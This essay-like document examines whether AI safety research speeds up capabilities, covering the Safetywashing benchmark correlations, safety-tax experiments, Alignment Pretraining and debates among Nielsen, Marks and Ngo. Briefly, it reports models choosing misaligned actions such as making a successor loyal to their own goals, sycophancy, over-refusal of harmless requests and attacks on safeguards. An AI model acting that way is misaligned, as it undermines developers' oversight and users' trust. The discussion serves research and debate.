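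They filled in several sample questionnaires themselves. One was for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. They answered that the method improves the balance between safety and capabilities because it makes models more secure while lowering their ordinary accuracy and raising training costs. But they added that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. Another questionnaire was for their own Jiminy Cricket project, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. In it, they acknowledged modifying a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text faster, which also helps capability research. They thought this mattered little because similar tools already existed. Neither side effect would have shown up in the test scores of the models in those papers,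 which is a good reason to ask about them separately.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) answered the questions in *The Expertise Problem*, a paper on preference training when the people giving feedback know about different things. In a simulation with four artificial teachers, sending each comparison to the teacher best able to judge it raised a walking robot's average reward from 259 to 890. Asked how the work could speed up capabilities, they replied that learned rewards had already greatly improved language models and that further progress might bring existential risk closer. It might also let people with less expertise train AI systems for harmful purposes.

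In their defence, they argued that better reward models help AI keep up on hard-to-specify tasks, such as alignment research, and not only on tasks with easy targets, such as attracting clicks. They expected the overall effect on risk to be good but were unsure. They also said that people often describe the gains from reward modelling as "reducing the alignment tax", although those gains plausibly hasten transformative AI.

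The answer to the questionnaire was candid here, but authors fill it in about their own work, and others seldom check such judgements. Navaie (2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. This was a small pilot with a single reader, so the true proportion of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about a quarter.

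### A capability score for every model

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to replace these judgements with measurement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety, which is easy to do if more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark anyway. They set out to find which benchmarks have this weakness.

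They first collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge, for 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 26 chat models. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

Next they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. They used this sum, called the first principal component, as each model's capability score. It accounted for 78.3% of the variation among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a single number captures most of the differences between models on these tests.

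Finally, they scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

The five models in this table are invented, as are their scores.

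| Invented model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 40 | −2.0 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 60 | −0.5 | 42 | 85 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 0.0 | 55 | 70 |
| D | 30 | 70 | 0.5 | 51 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 80 | 2.0 | 68 | 60 |

With only two capability tests, the first component gives them equal weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. Model B is 0.71 standard deviations below average in maths and exactly average in knowledge, which gives −0.71/√2 = −0.5. The component accounts for 85% of the variation here. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

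rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, except that C and D swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resistance to flattery, they add up to 36, and the correlation is −0.8. In this invented group, more capable models are more truthful but flatter their users more.

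### High, low and negative correlations

The next table gives some of Ren and colleagues' actual results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
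| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as graded by an AI judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning people's votes against other chatbots | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks on safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
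| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most to the dispute about preference training because they measure how well a model satisfies people's preferences. A company can raise its score on either by training a larger model, without learning anything new about alignment.

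It is also hard to guess from a benchmark's subject whether it tracks capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but the first tests whether a model recognises wrongdoing and the second whether it avoids it. Tests of resistance to hostile inputs also differ in how they correlate with capability. AdvGLUE, which adds typing errors and misleading wording to ordinary language tasks, has a correlation of 0.66, about the same as the original tasks. The tests using the three attacks on chatbots' safeguards that Ren and colleagues tried all have negative correlations.

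Sometimes the choice of formula decides the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and what happens (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong). For a model that always states confidence c and is right with probability p, it works out as

Brier score = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Only the first term concerns calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but always gives 99% as its confidence, and it scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second model's higher accuracy more than makes up for its overconfidence. Among chat models, performance on the Brier score has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation falls to 0.20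 for a measure that uses only the calibration term.

### What the correlations leave open

These correlations compare different models, so they don't show how a safety method changes any one model. In the invented example, suppose a researcher trains model C to be more honest, and its truthfulness score rises from 55 to 65 while its maths and knowledge scores stay the same. This is a pure safety gain, even though the benchmark's correlation with capability is 0.9. The correlation doesn't change, because C still ranks second for truthfulness. Conversely, a method that reduces flattery could also improve maths, even though flattery resistance is negatively correlated with capability.

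A high correlation with capability means that a better score from a more capable model is weak evidence of safety research. It also suggests that the problem being measured may shrink as models improve, so researchers might do more good elsewhere. But capability may not be causing the better scores, because the companies that train the strongest models may also do the most safety training. Safety training can't explain the whole correlation, though, since TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 among base models.

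Rankings also don't show how much scores differ. If the weakest model scores 50 on a safety test and the strongest scores 52, the correlation could be perfect even though capability barely affects the score. Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark is most open to abuse when scores also rise steeply with capability. Their cut-off of 0.40 is uncertain too. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and some of the models belong to the same families, which weakens the evidence further.

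Correlation with capability is also hard to interpret for QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with a correlation of 0.78. Ren and colleagues count them as safety benchmarks because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight. Such an experiment can measure whether a weak judge reaches the right answer with help from a stronger model that it can't fully trust. The stronger model's accuracy is part of the set-up, so its correlation with capability doesn't show whether the oversight method works. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations of scalable oversight don't separate safety from general accuracy, and that much of this work amounts to improving answers in mathematics and science.

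Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers would keep doing it. In research on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures, for example, early measures corrected for a model's general accuracy, but researchers gradually stopped using them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores in whatever way is easiest. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures safety, however, since a test that gave random scores would also have almost no correlation.

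### One capability score but several kinds of safety

Later work casts doubt on whether anyone could build a single safety score to compare with the capability score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability usually ranked models similarly, while those meant to test the same aspect of safety often did not. A concept such as harmlessness may have several parts, so the paper doesn't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

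*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A method can therefore improve one safety score and worsen another without changing capability.

For AI agents, the answer depends heavily on which models researchers include. Two agent-safety tests had seemed to rank a small group of models in opposite orders, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that this pattern disappeared with 18 models. The typical correlation between agent-safety benchmarks was only 0.22, and leaving out Meta's models changed the main component, so the paper does not infer a general safety factor. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models make unsafe choices when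 acting as agents, found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models and also among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was strong and much safer. On tests like these, developers can't expect ordinary progress to make models safer, and a better score is less likely to reflect only a capability gain.

### Training with and without the method

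The direct way to test whether a method raises capability is to train one copy of a model with it and one without, on equal budgets, and compare their safety and capability. The result may reveal a capabilities externality or an alignment tax, such as InstructGPT's drop in scores on reading tests. The comparison doesn't measure any benefit other researchers get from reusing the method elsewhere, so the questionnaire remains useful.

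Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, ran a before-and-after version of this test on reasoning models. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal consist of a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning about each request. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

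| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated those answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model was still nearly twice as likely to give a harmful answer as it had been before reasoning training.

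Two other reasoning models each lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one of them, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point (two questions out of 198), but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. All three models started from the same base model, and SafeChain's developers had reported that their data improved reasoning on some tests. DirectRefusal may also have weakened reasoning by teaching the model to think briefly about everything. Training a third copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the loss came from brevity and how much from learning to refuse.

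Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's reasoning ability so little because a related model had written the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a similar idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble what the model being trained would naturally produce. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with DirectRefusal and 21.2% with another dataset, and the models stayed as safe. The further the training data was from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability the model lost. Much of the safety tax therefore seems to come from how developers write the examples. But the comparison is with a model that ordinary safety training had damaged, so the gains show that the tax shrank, not that the model became more capable than it was before safety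 training.

Definitions of the tax can hide that last possibility. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes, which rules out by definition the gains that Anthropic found in its larger models. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer with automatically checkable rewards, starts from a neutral quantity:

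change in reasoning = performance after safety training − performance before it

The tax is the size of the change if the change is negative, and zero otherwise. A method that leaves a reasoning score at 60% and one that raises it from 60% to 70% therefore both have a tax of zero. The second has a capabilities externality of ten percentage points, which readers will see only if the researchers report the change itself.

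## Whether technical safety work must add to capability

Safety training doesn't always make a model more capable. Training with DirectRefusal, for example, lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by 31 points. People who think technical safety work must still add to AI capability argue that making a model do what people want also makes it useful, that companies discard safety methods that cost them too much, and that a technical society can respond to a danger only with more technique.

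### Doing what people ask

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work, such as preference training and constitutional AI, "extremely accelerationist". He writes that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2016 learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs, newspapers would still be mentioning AI briefly on their inside pages. A well-behaved model appeals to customers, developers who want to build on it, investors and governments.

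He also compares alignment methods to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. A control like this can help a technology spread without making it more powerful, since a trigger doesn't make the explosion bigger. Nuclear weapons also have locks that stop unauthorised people from setting them off. These locks make a bomb harder to use, but a government that trusts them may be willing to keep bombs in more places.

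Nielsen concludes that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work and that the usual division between the two is false. He distinguishes this view from the common claim that alignment work is intrinsically accelerationist. He says he is torn between doing practical alignment work and avoiding it, because it may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems but may also hasten a disaster that it does little to prevent.

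The claim that the link is inherent also assumes that developers and users mostly want a system to do useful things. If so, better alignment makes the system more useful. Suppose a model is able to complete 80% of the tasks people give it but tries to do what they meant only 50% of the time. It completes 40% of the tasks. If alignment training raises that share to 90%, the model completes 72%, although its underlying ability is unchanged.

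The gain becomes smaller as models get better at following intentions. Going from 98% to 99% raises the share of completed tasks only from 78.4% to 79.2%. But the same improvement can matter a lot for AI agents that work through many steps. If a task has 50 steps and an agent has an independent 98% chance of following the user's intention at each step, it follows the intention at every step in about 36% of tasks. At 99% per step, it does so in about 60%. The link between alignment and usefulness may therefore be stronger for agents than for chatbots.

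Alignment doesn't always make a model more useful. A model that follows its developer's instructions to refuse a user's request is less useful to that user. Some alignment work also concerns behavior that rarely comes up in ordinary use, such as resisting shutdown.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to improve models' behaviour in situations of this kind. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them about 1% of the text was invented documents about AI systems that behaved well. They then gave each model choices between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

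After Tice and colleagues trained the models further to act as assistants, the model with the extra documents averaged 45% on seven capability tests, and the model without them averaged 49%. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so part of the difference may be chance. The models were also small, and the alignment questions required only a choice between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Still, one model became much better aligned with its developers' wishes on these questions without an overall gain in capability. Alignment makes a model more useful where misalignment was limiting its use, but not necessarily elsewhere.

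### Whether an unavoidable link is a reason to stop

Sam Marks of Anthropic accepts much of the critics' case. In his replies to *What just happened?*, he calls it "basically inevitable" that progress on alignment will speed up the commercial use of AI, and therefore capabilities. He says many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults. He thinks methods that solve the deeper problems of more powerful systems, which some researchers distinguish from today's faults, will very likely improve current models too. He also thinks it is productive to study today's faults as analogies for later ones. He says some of his recent work makes Anthropic's models more commercially valuable.

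The results of Tice and colleagues only partly fit his expectation. Their questions were about deeper problems, such as deception and power-seeking, and the models that improved on these questions did slightly worse on ordinary tests. A company might still find such a model easier to sell, but the experiment didn't examine this.

Marks thinks the link is far from decisive, because what alignment work has achieved also counts. He says models as capable as today's could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly don't. They also could have been very good at making money but useless for gathering information about the risks, investigating other AI systems or helping to align them. He thinks AI companies compete mainly on intelligence and only secondarily on alignment, since a very intelligent model is valuable even if it isn't especially well aligned. If he is right, alignment work may unavoidably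 speed up AI development, but not by much.

He compares some alignment researchers to engineers who work on weapons targeting to reduce civilian deaths, knowing that more accurate weapons will also make their army more effective. Whether the engineers should do this work depends on how many lives it saves and how much it helps the army.

Ngo replies in *What just happened?* that nobody can reliably make the comparison Marks asks for. He agrees that many things have gone better than people expected but attributes most of this to luck. He also rejects the idea that events were inevitable, and says he wrote his history partly to show that particular people's choices led to the present situation. Karen Hao goes further in *Empire of AI*, arguing that only OpenAI could have produced such enormous models and the race that followed. Ngo thinks she is wrong because she ignores how quickly computing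 power was becoming cheaper.

Marks and Ngo disagree less about inevitability than they seem to, because Marks describes what follows once researchers make progress on alignment, while Ngo asks why they chose particular projects at particular companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has since left the industry for Britain's AI Security Institute, made an admission similar to Marks's in a passage that Ngo quotes, saying that technical safety work in AI laboratories improves safety and also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but found them uncomfortable to live with day to day. His statement concerns work inside the laboratories, where the people who develop a method work close to the people who can put it into a product.

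### Which methods companies keep

If companies keep only the safety methods that raise capability or lower it slightly, the methods in use will be better for capability, on average, than the full set that researchers develop. For example, eight methods might give equal protection and change a model's test score by −8, −6, −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4 points, an average loss of two points. If companies reject every method that lowers the score by more than two points, the remaining five raise it by an average of 0.4 points.

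Two of those five still lower the score, so competition can eliminate methods with serious drawbacks and still leave some that don't add capability. Competition also distorts the evidence. Someone who looked only at the methods in commercial use would think that safety work tends to raise capability, though only two of the eight methods do. Preference training may be so prominent in the dispute partly because its benefits were so large. Critics rarely mention methods whose drawbacks kept anyone from adopting them.

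Tice and colleagues also predict that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques with a low safety tax, which for them includes both lost capability and the difficulty of putting a technique into practice. They therefore advise researchers to design methods that fit into companies' existing training. If researchers follow this advice, they will be selecting for low-tax methods before any company chooses one. Tice and colleagues' own method needs no new algorithm, and adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. But it still lowers scores by two to four points on average, so a method with a low safety tax doesn't have to improve capability.

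Nielsen (2026) suggests in *Which Future?* that markets will pay for safety when customers bear the harm quickly and can see its cause. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, or falls on other people, as air pollution does. Nielsen expects many harms from very powerful AI to be of these kinds. Even airlines forgo some safety improvements. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told him that rear-facing seats would be very slightly safer, but airlines don't install them because passengers hate them.

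Selection can also affect who does the research. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people who work on safety at a large AI company are likely to have roughly the interests and beliefs that the market wants. An essay in Reboot argues that OpenAI's staff may be sincerely interested in their work, but that the company's need for revenue will always help shape its technical decisions, even if it doesn't fully determine them.

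Outside the companies, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replying to *What just happened?*, says that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable. It wrote nothing about them and worked on theory instead, but had trouble keeping staff and getting funding. The member thinks the group would have grown faster if it had pursued the capability ideas. The pressure to pursue them was strong, but the group resisted it, and its funding did increase in 2026.

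Ellul's automatism is a stricter claim than this argument, which requires only that companies with expensive methods tend to drop them or lose business. In *Technique and Control*, Ellul's technician compares the available methods by cost and chance of success and recommends the most efficient one. This comparison gives a single answer only after somebody has decided which costs and successes to count. A developer that counts the risk of lawsuits may choose a different safeguard from one that counts only test scores. Competition limits what companies can afford to consider, but courts, customers and governments also influence what they count.

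### When only technical answers count

Ellul's argument about the whole technical system doesn't depend on any one method. By his reasoning, if AI systems misbehave, people will look for a method to correct them, and hardly anyone will see not building them as a solution. A safeguard could then make one model less capable and still help AI as a whole keep growing, because people would believe they were dealing with the problem.

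Nielsen thinks many technically minded people in AI safety wanted to help and chose alignment because they saw they could make progress on it. He compares them to a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics and trains only for arm strength, which helps at first but past a certain point makes the swimmer worse. He thinks the main danger is the power that AI will give people, who could use even a perfectly obedient system to design weapons. Better alignment doesn't remove that danger and may bring it closer.

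Nielsen also describes a feedback loop in which companies train more people in technical alignment, these people make the systems easier to adopt, and wider adoption leads companies to train even more people. When he raises his objection, alignment researchers usually answer that governance and policy also need work. He replies that laws can't change which dangerous technologies are possible, and that protecting society from them will take much more than policy.

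But people sometimes respond to a technical danger by stopping the work, which requires no new technique. Nielsen gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists had been working towards parts of such organisms out of curiosity. Many of them then helped publish a warning that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and publicly gave up the work. This was an easier decision than stopping AI development would be, because no large industry was pressing them to continue.

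Ellul's own history includes similar cases. *Technique and Control* recounts that guilds forbade their members to use some available innovations, and that the medieval church judged techniques by religious standards instead of by their results. Ellul thought these obstacles had largely disappeared by the nineteenth century. Heystee adds that Ellul considered the rise of modern technique a coincidence, unlike the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who saw it as the final expression of a destiny thousands of years old. Ellul didn't think this origin mattered much once modern technique existed. But it matters for the claim about safety work, because if technique grows by itself only under certain social conditions, the growth isn't a property of each method.

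### Critics of autonomous technology

Nielsen doubts that technology follows a fixed path. He argues that even if early inventions are almost inevitable, the number of possible designs later grows so quickly that people will never build most of them, and that their ideas and institutions determine which ones they do build. Several historians, sociologists and philosophers have made similar objections to theories like Ellul's.

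*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, examines how the bicycle got its modern form. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and showed off their skill, while many other people thought it was dangerous. No calculation of efficiency could determine the best design, since these groups wanted different things.

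Their account of the air-filled tyre is even closer to the dispute about AI. The tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't consider a problem. When bicycles with air tyres started winning races, the cyclists accepted them as a way to go faster. A remedy for one group's problem had improved performance for another group, much as preference training did. This depended both on what the cyclists wanted and on the tyres actually being faster. Pinch and Bijker's approach explains why people adopt a safety method for other purposes better than it explains why the method works for those purposes.

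AI developers also disagree about what a safe product is. Nielsen notes that Elon Musk's company xAI uses preference training and content filters in its chatbot, Grok, but tunes them differently from OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggests that Musk may want customers who see themselves as edgier, or may be willing to lose money to change social norms. Competition therefore doesn't force every company to adopt the same safeguards.

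The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a critic of Ellul, argues that technical standards reflect earlier social decisions. One of his examples is the boilers on American steamboats, whose explosions killed thousands of people in the early nineteenth century before Congress imposed strict safety rules in 1852. Stronger boilers cost more, but once every owner had to use them, engineers took the required strength for granted and looked for savings elsewhere. If the same happened with AI, a safeguard that lowers performance would put a company at a disadvantage only until its rivals had to use it too. But one government could regulate American steamboats, whereas AI companies compete across borders.

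The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between Ellul and these critics. He thought people could shape a large technical system fairly freely while it was young, but that it gained momentum as equipment, skills and careers came to depend on it. After the First World War, for example, the German chemical company BASF had plants and engineers for making ammonia at high pressure, and it looked for other products to make in a similar way. Ellul's example of the underemployed road-builders is much like this one, but Hughes thought outside pressure could still redirect such a system, though with difficulty.

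Hughes also used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that has fallen behind and holds back the rest. Engineers concentrate on that part, and the whole system advances when they fix it. GPT-3's ability to do what ordinary users asked lagged in this way. Preference training largely fixed the problem, which helps explain why its commercial effect was so large. By the same reasoning, a safeguard against a danger that isn't delaying AI development should do little to speed it up. That could change if companies started delaying models because of the danger.

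Langdon Winner, a political theorist, defends a limited version of Ellul's thesis in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argues that organisations often adjust their aims to suit the methods they already have, which he calls reverse adaptation, but he doesn't think technology has a will of its own. An AI company would be engaging in reverse adaptation if it came to define safety as whatever its training can improve and its tests can measure. Evidence that people made choices at every stage wouldn't refute Winner, because their methods might already have narrowed the aims they were choosing between. He later criticised work like Pinch and Bijker's for concentrating on groups that influenced a design and neglecting people who never had a say in it.

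Another of Winner's essays, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), distinguishes technologies that require a particular social arrangement from those merely compatible with one. Similarly, some safety methods may raise capability wherever people use them, while others may do so only because of how companies use them in a race.

### Safety work that takes something away

Refusals reduce what a model will do for its users, but they can make it a better product, because a school or an employer may prefer a chatbot that won't write certain things. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that OpenAI did some of its early work of this kind because it wanted to stop people from using GPT-2 to write pornography. He recalls that most of the company's alignment researchers saw the work as a step towards guardrails against catastrophe. The same safeguard can lower a model's score on reasoning tests, protect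 the company's reputation and give researchers practice for more serious dangers.

Removing dangerous knowledge is a clearer counterexample. Evo 2 is an AI model of DNA developed at the Arc Institute, a research organisation. Its developers trained it on sequences from about 128,000 genomes. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the model would be unable to generate human viruses. According to Nielsen, the model treats real human viruses as biologically implausible and is extremely bad at generating them. The omission also has a medical downside, because gene therapy needs viruses that can infect people and avoid their immune systems.

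Nielsen doesn't consider this a serious approach to safety. The Arc Institute released the model and its training code openly, so he is nearly certain that someone could quickly restore the missing ability by training the model on human viruses. Companies working on gene therapy have a reason to do so. In a related study, a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open language model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. The safeguard may not last, but that doesn't make it a gain in capability, because removing it would give the model roughly the abilities it would have had if the developers had included the data.

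Removing text from the training data can also have little effect on capability. Tice and colleagues replaced about 9% of one model's pretraining text to remove most of the discussion of AI. The model made misaligned choices 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, and after assistant training it averaged 48% on the capability tests instead of 49%. Developers might keep using a method like this under competition even though it gives them nothing to sell.

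Security work protects a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. It doesn't change what the model can do. Access controls take staff time and can slow research, and they may slow the spread of AI, because a rival who can't steal a model has to train one. But good security may lead a company to add capability. Customers with confidential data will prefer a company with good security, and a company that trusts its security may develop a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to keep on its computers.

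The effect of an independent audit depends on what the auditors look for and who receives the results. If they tell a regulator only whether a model passed, the developer learns little that would help it build a stronger one. A detailed report on where an AI agent fails helps the developer more, because it can train the agent on those failures. A company can also advertise a good result. Auditors with the power to stop a release can slow a company down, while those who only advise it may mainly reassure its customers.

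Evo 2 is a counterexample to the claim that every technical safety method makes models more capable. The claim that safety work always helps the AI industry grow is harder to refute, because any safeguard might make somebody more willing to buy, fund or permit AI. Defenders of that claim would need to show that a particular safeguard had this effect and that the effect outweighed the safeguard's drawbacks.

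### Whether any case could count against the thesis

Ellul's version is even harder to test. If a safeguard raises capability, it fits his account of technique growing through its own remedies. If it lowers capability and companies drop it, it fits automatism. If a government makes it compulsory, the law and its inspectors are also technique by his definition. Fire safety would count as technique too. According to Nielsen, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it by 2014. Most of that protection comes from building materials, fire codes and alarms, and people still use ordinary matches.

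Someone who deliberately chose a less efficient method wouldn't refute Ellul either. As Heystee explains Ellul's view, work isn't technical to the extent that the person doing it makes a meaningful choice, so this case wouldn't count as a counterexample. Ellul admits that people still make such choices, but he thinks technical societies systematically exclude these choices and that they are becoming less common. Evidence could count against this part of the thesis because it is a prediction about the world.

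A supporter of the thesis might predict that within five years, competing AI companies will have abandoned every safeguard that reduces performance by more than a set amount and isn't required by law. The prediction would fail if several companies kept such safeguards while their rivals did without them. The supporter would need to specify in advance how to measure the performance loss and what counts as abandoning a safeguard, or people could reinterpret almost any result to fit. The broader claim that AI development will resume elsewhere after a company or country stops also needs a deadline, or a pause of any length would be consistent with it.

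Even if the prediction came true, it would show that competition had removed expensive safeguards, not that safety methods are bound to raise capability. An effect inherent in a method should appear whoever uses it, including a public laboratory with no customers or rivals. Preference training would probably still raise capability there, since the laboratory's own staff would find the model easier to use, but leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data would not. An effect that comes from competition should weaken when the same rule binds every competitor. Researchers could test this by comparing countries that require an expensive safeguard with countries where it is optional. If companies kept the safeguard only where the law required it, the pressure to drop it would come from competition, and governments could reduce that pressure by requiring it in more places.

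## Choosing and releasing safety work to limit its effect on capability

Researchers and their employers decide which safety problems to study and who sees the results. People on both sides of the dispute have proposed ways to make these decisions so that safety work adds less to capability, and a few organisations have tried them.

### Advancing protection first

The oldest proposal is to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put it forward in 2002, and *Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed it for governments and research funders. The paper recommends delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, whether by making a dangerous technology safer, defending people against it or replacing it. Governments had already done this when they subsidised wind and solar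 power to replace coal.

An AI safety project helps on balance if it speeds up the arrival of reliable ways to control AI by more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 12 years and reliable control in 15. A project that brings control forward by a year and dangerous AI by three months narrows the gap from 36 months to 27. If it instead brought dangerous AI forward by 14 months, the gap would grow to 38.

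Sandbrink and colleagues think people can sometimes predict technologies' effects well enough to choose which to develop first, and that changing the order can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Clean energy is an easier case than AI safety, though, because a better solar panel doesn't improve coal plants, whereas preference training changed the same models that companies were selling. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI development ranged from one week to sixteen.

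Ngo says that the alignment community's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he blames that plan for much of what went wrong. He argues in *What just happened?* that the future could go so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which a favourite project helps. He compares such a researcher to an investor who thinks the stock market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. The difficulty for both is that other people are making closely connected decisions. He thinks researchers should choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group, partly because others will copy them. A project that helps if one team does it but does harm if ten do would fail this test.

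Conjecture would still let researchers weigh risks and benefits, but would require an overwhelming case before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of safety. It argues that money and prestige favour such work and that any group can go ahead without asking the others. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a risky project is worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. A commenter who had worked on safety at DeepMind disputed the claim about incentives. In his experience, safety researchers feel uneasy about contributing to the danger, and their friends expect them to work on safety. Even if he is right about most of them, a risky project can still go ahead if one group misjudges it.

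Rules like these would mainly affect methods that make models more useful or that other developers can reuse. They are less suited to safeguards, which can let a developer release a model sooner without changing what it can do.

### Research aimed at understanding

Ngo has given up on promoting alignment research as a field. He thinks research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have integrity.

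Marks took this as a call to keep safety researchers away from capability questions, and objected that it would damage the science. He argued that alignment and capability aren't really separate subjects, so anyone who studies one soon has questions about the other. He thinks researchers who avoid those questions do worse work, and that those who pursue them in secret also hold the science back. He also defended Christiano's decision to begin with preference training. Someone who wants to know whether debate between AI systems helps people judge them has to compare it with a simpler method. Without that comparison, any improvement might come from the human judgements that both methods use. Marks also distrusts insights that nobody can apply, since practical use is a good way to tell real findings from illusions.

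Ngo answered that he doesn't want to forbid any questions. He objects to researchers asking only whether a method works, because they learn so little from the answer. He would rather they tried to explain things that surprise them, even when the explanation is relevant to capability. One of his examples is double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model gets larger. He thinks debate is also worth studying this way, whether or not it beats a simpler method.

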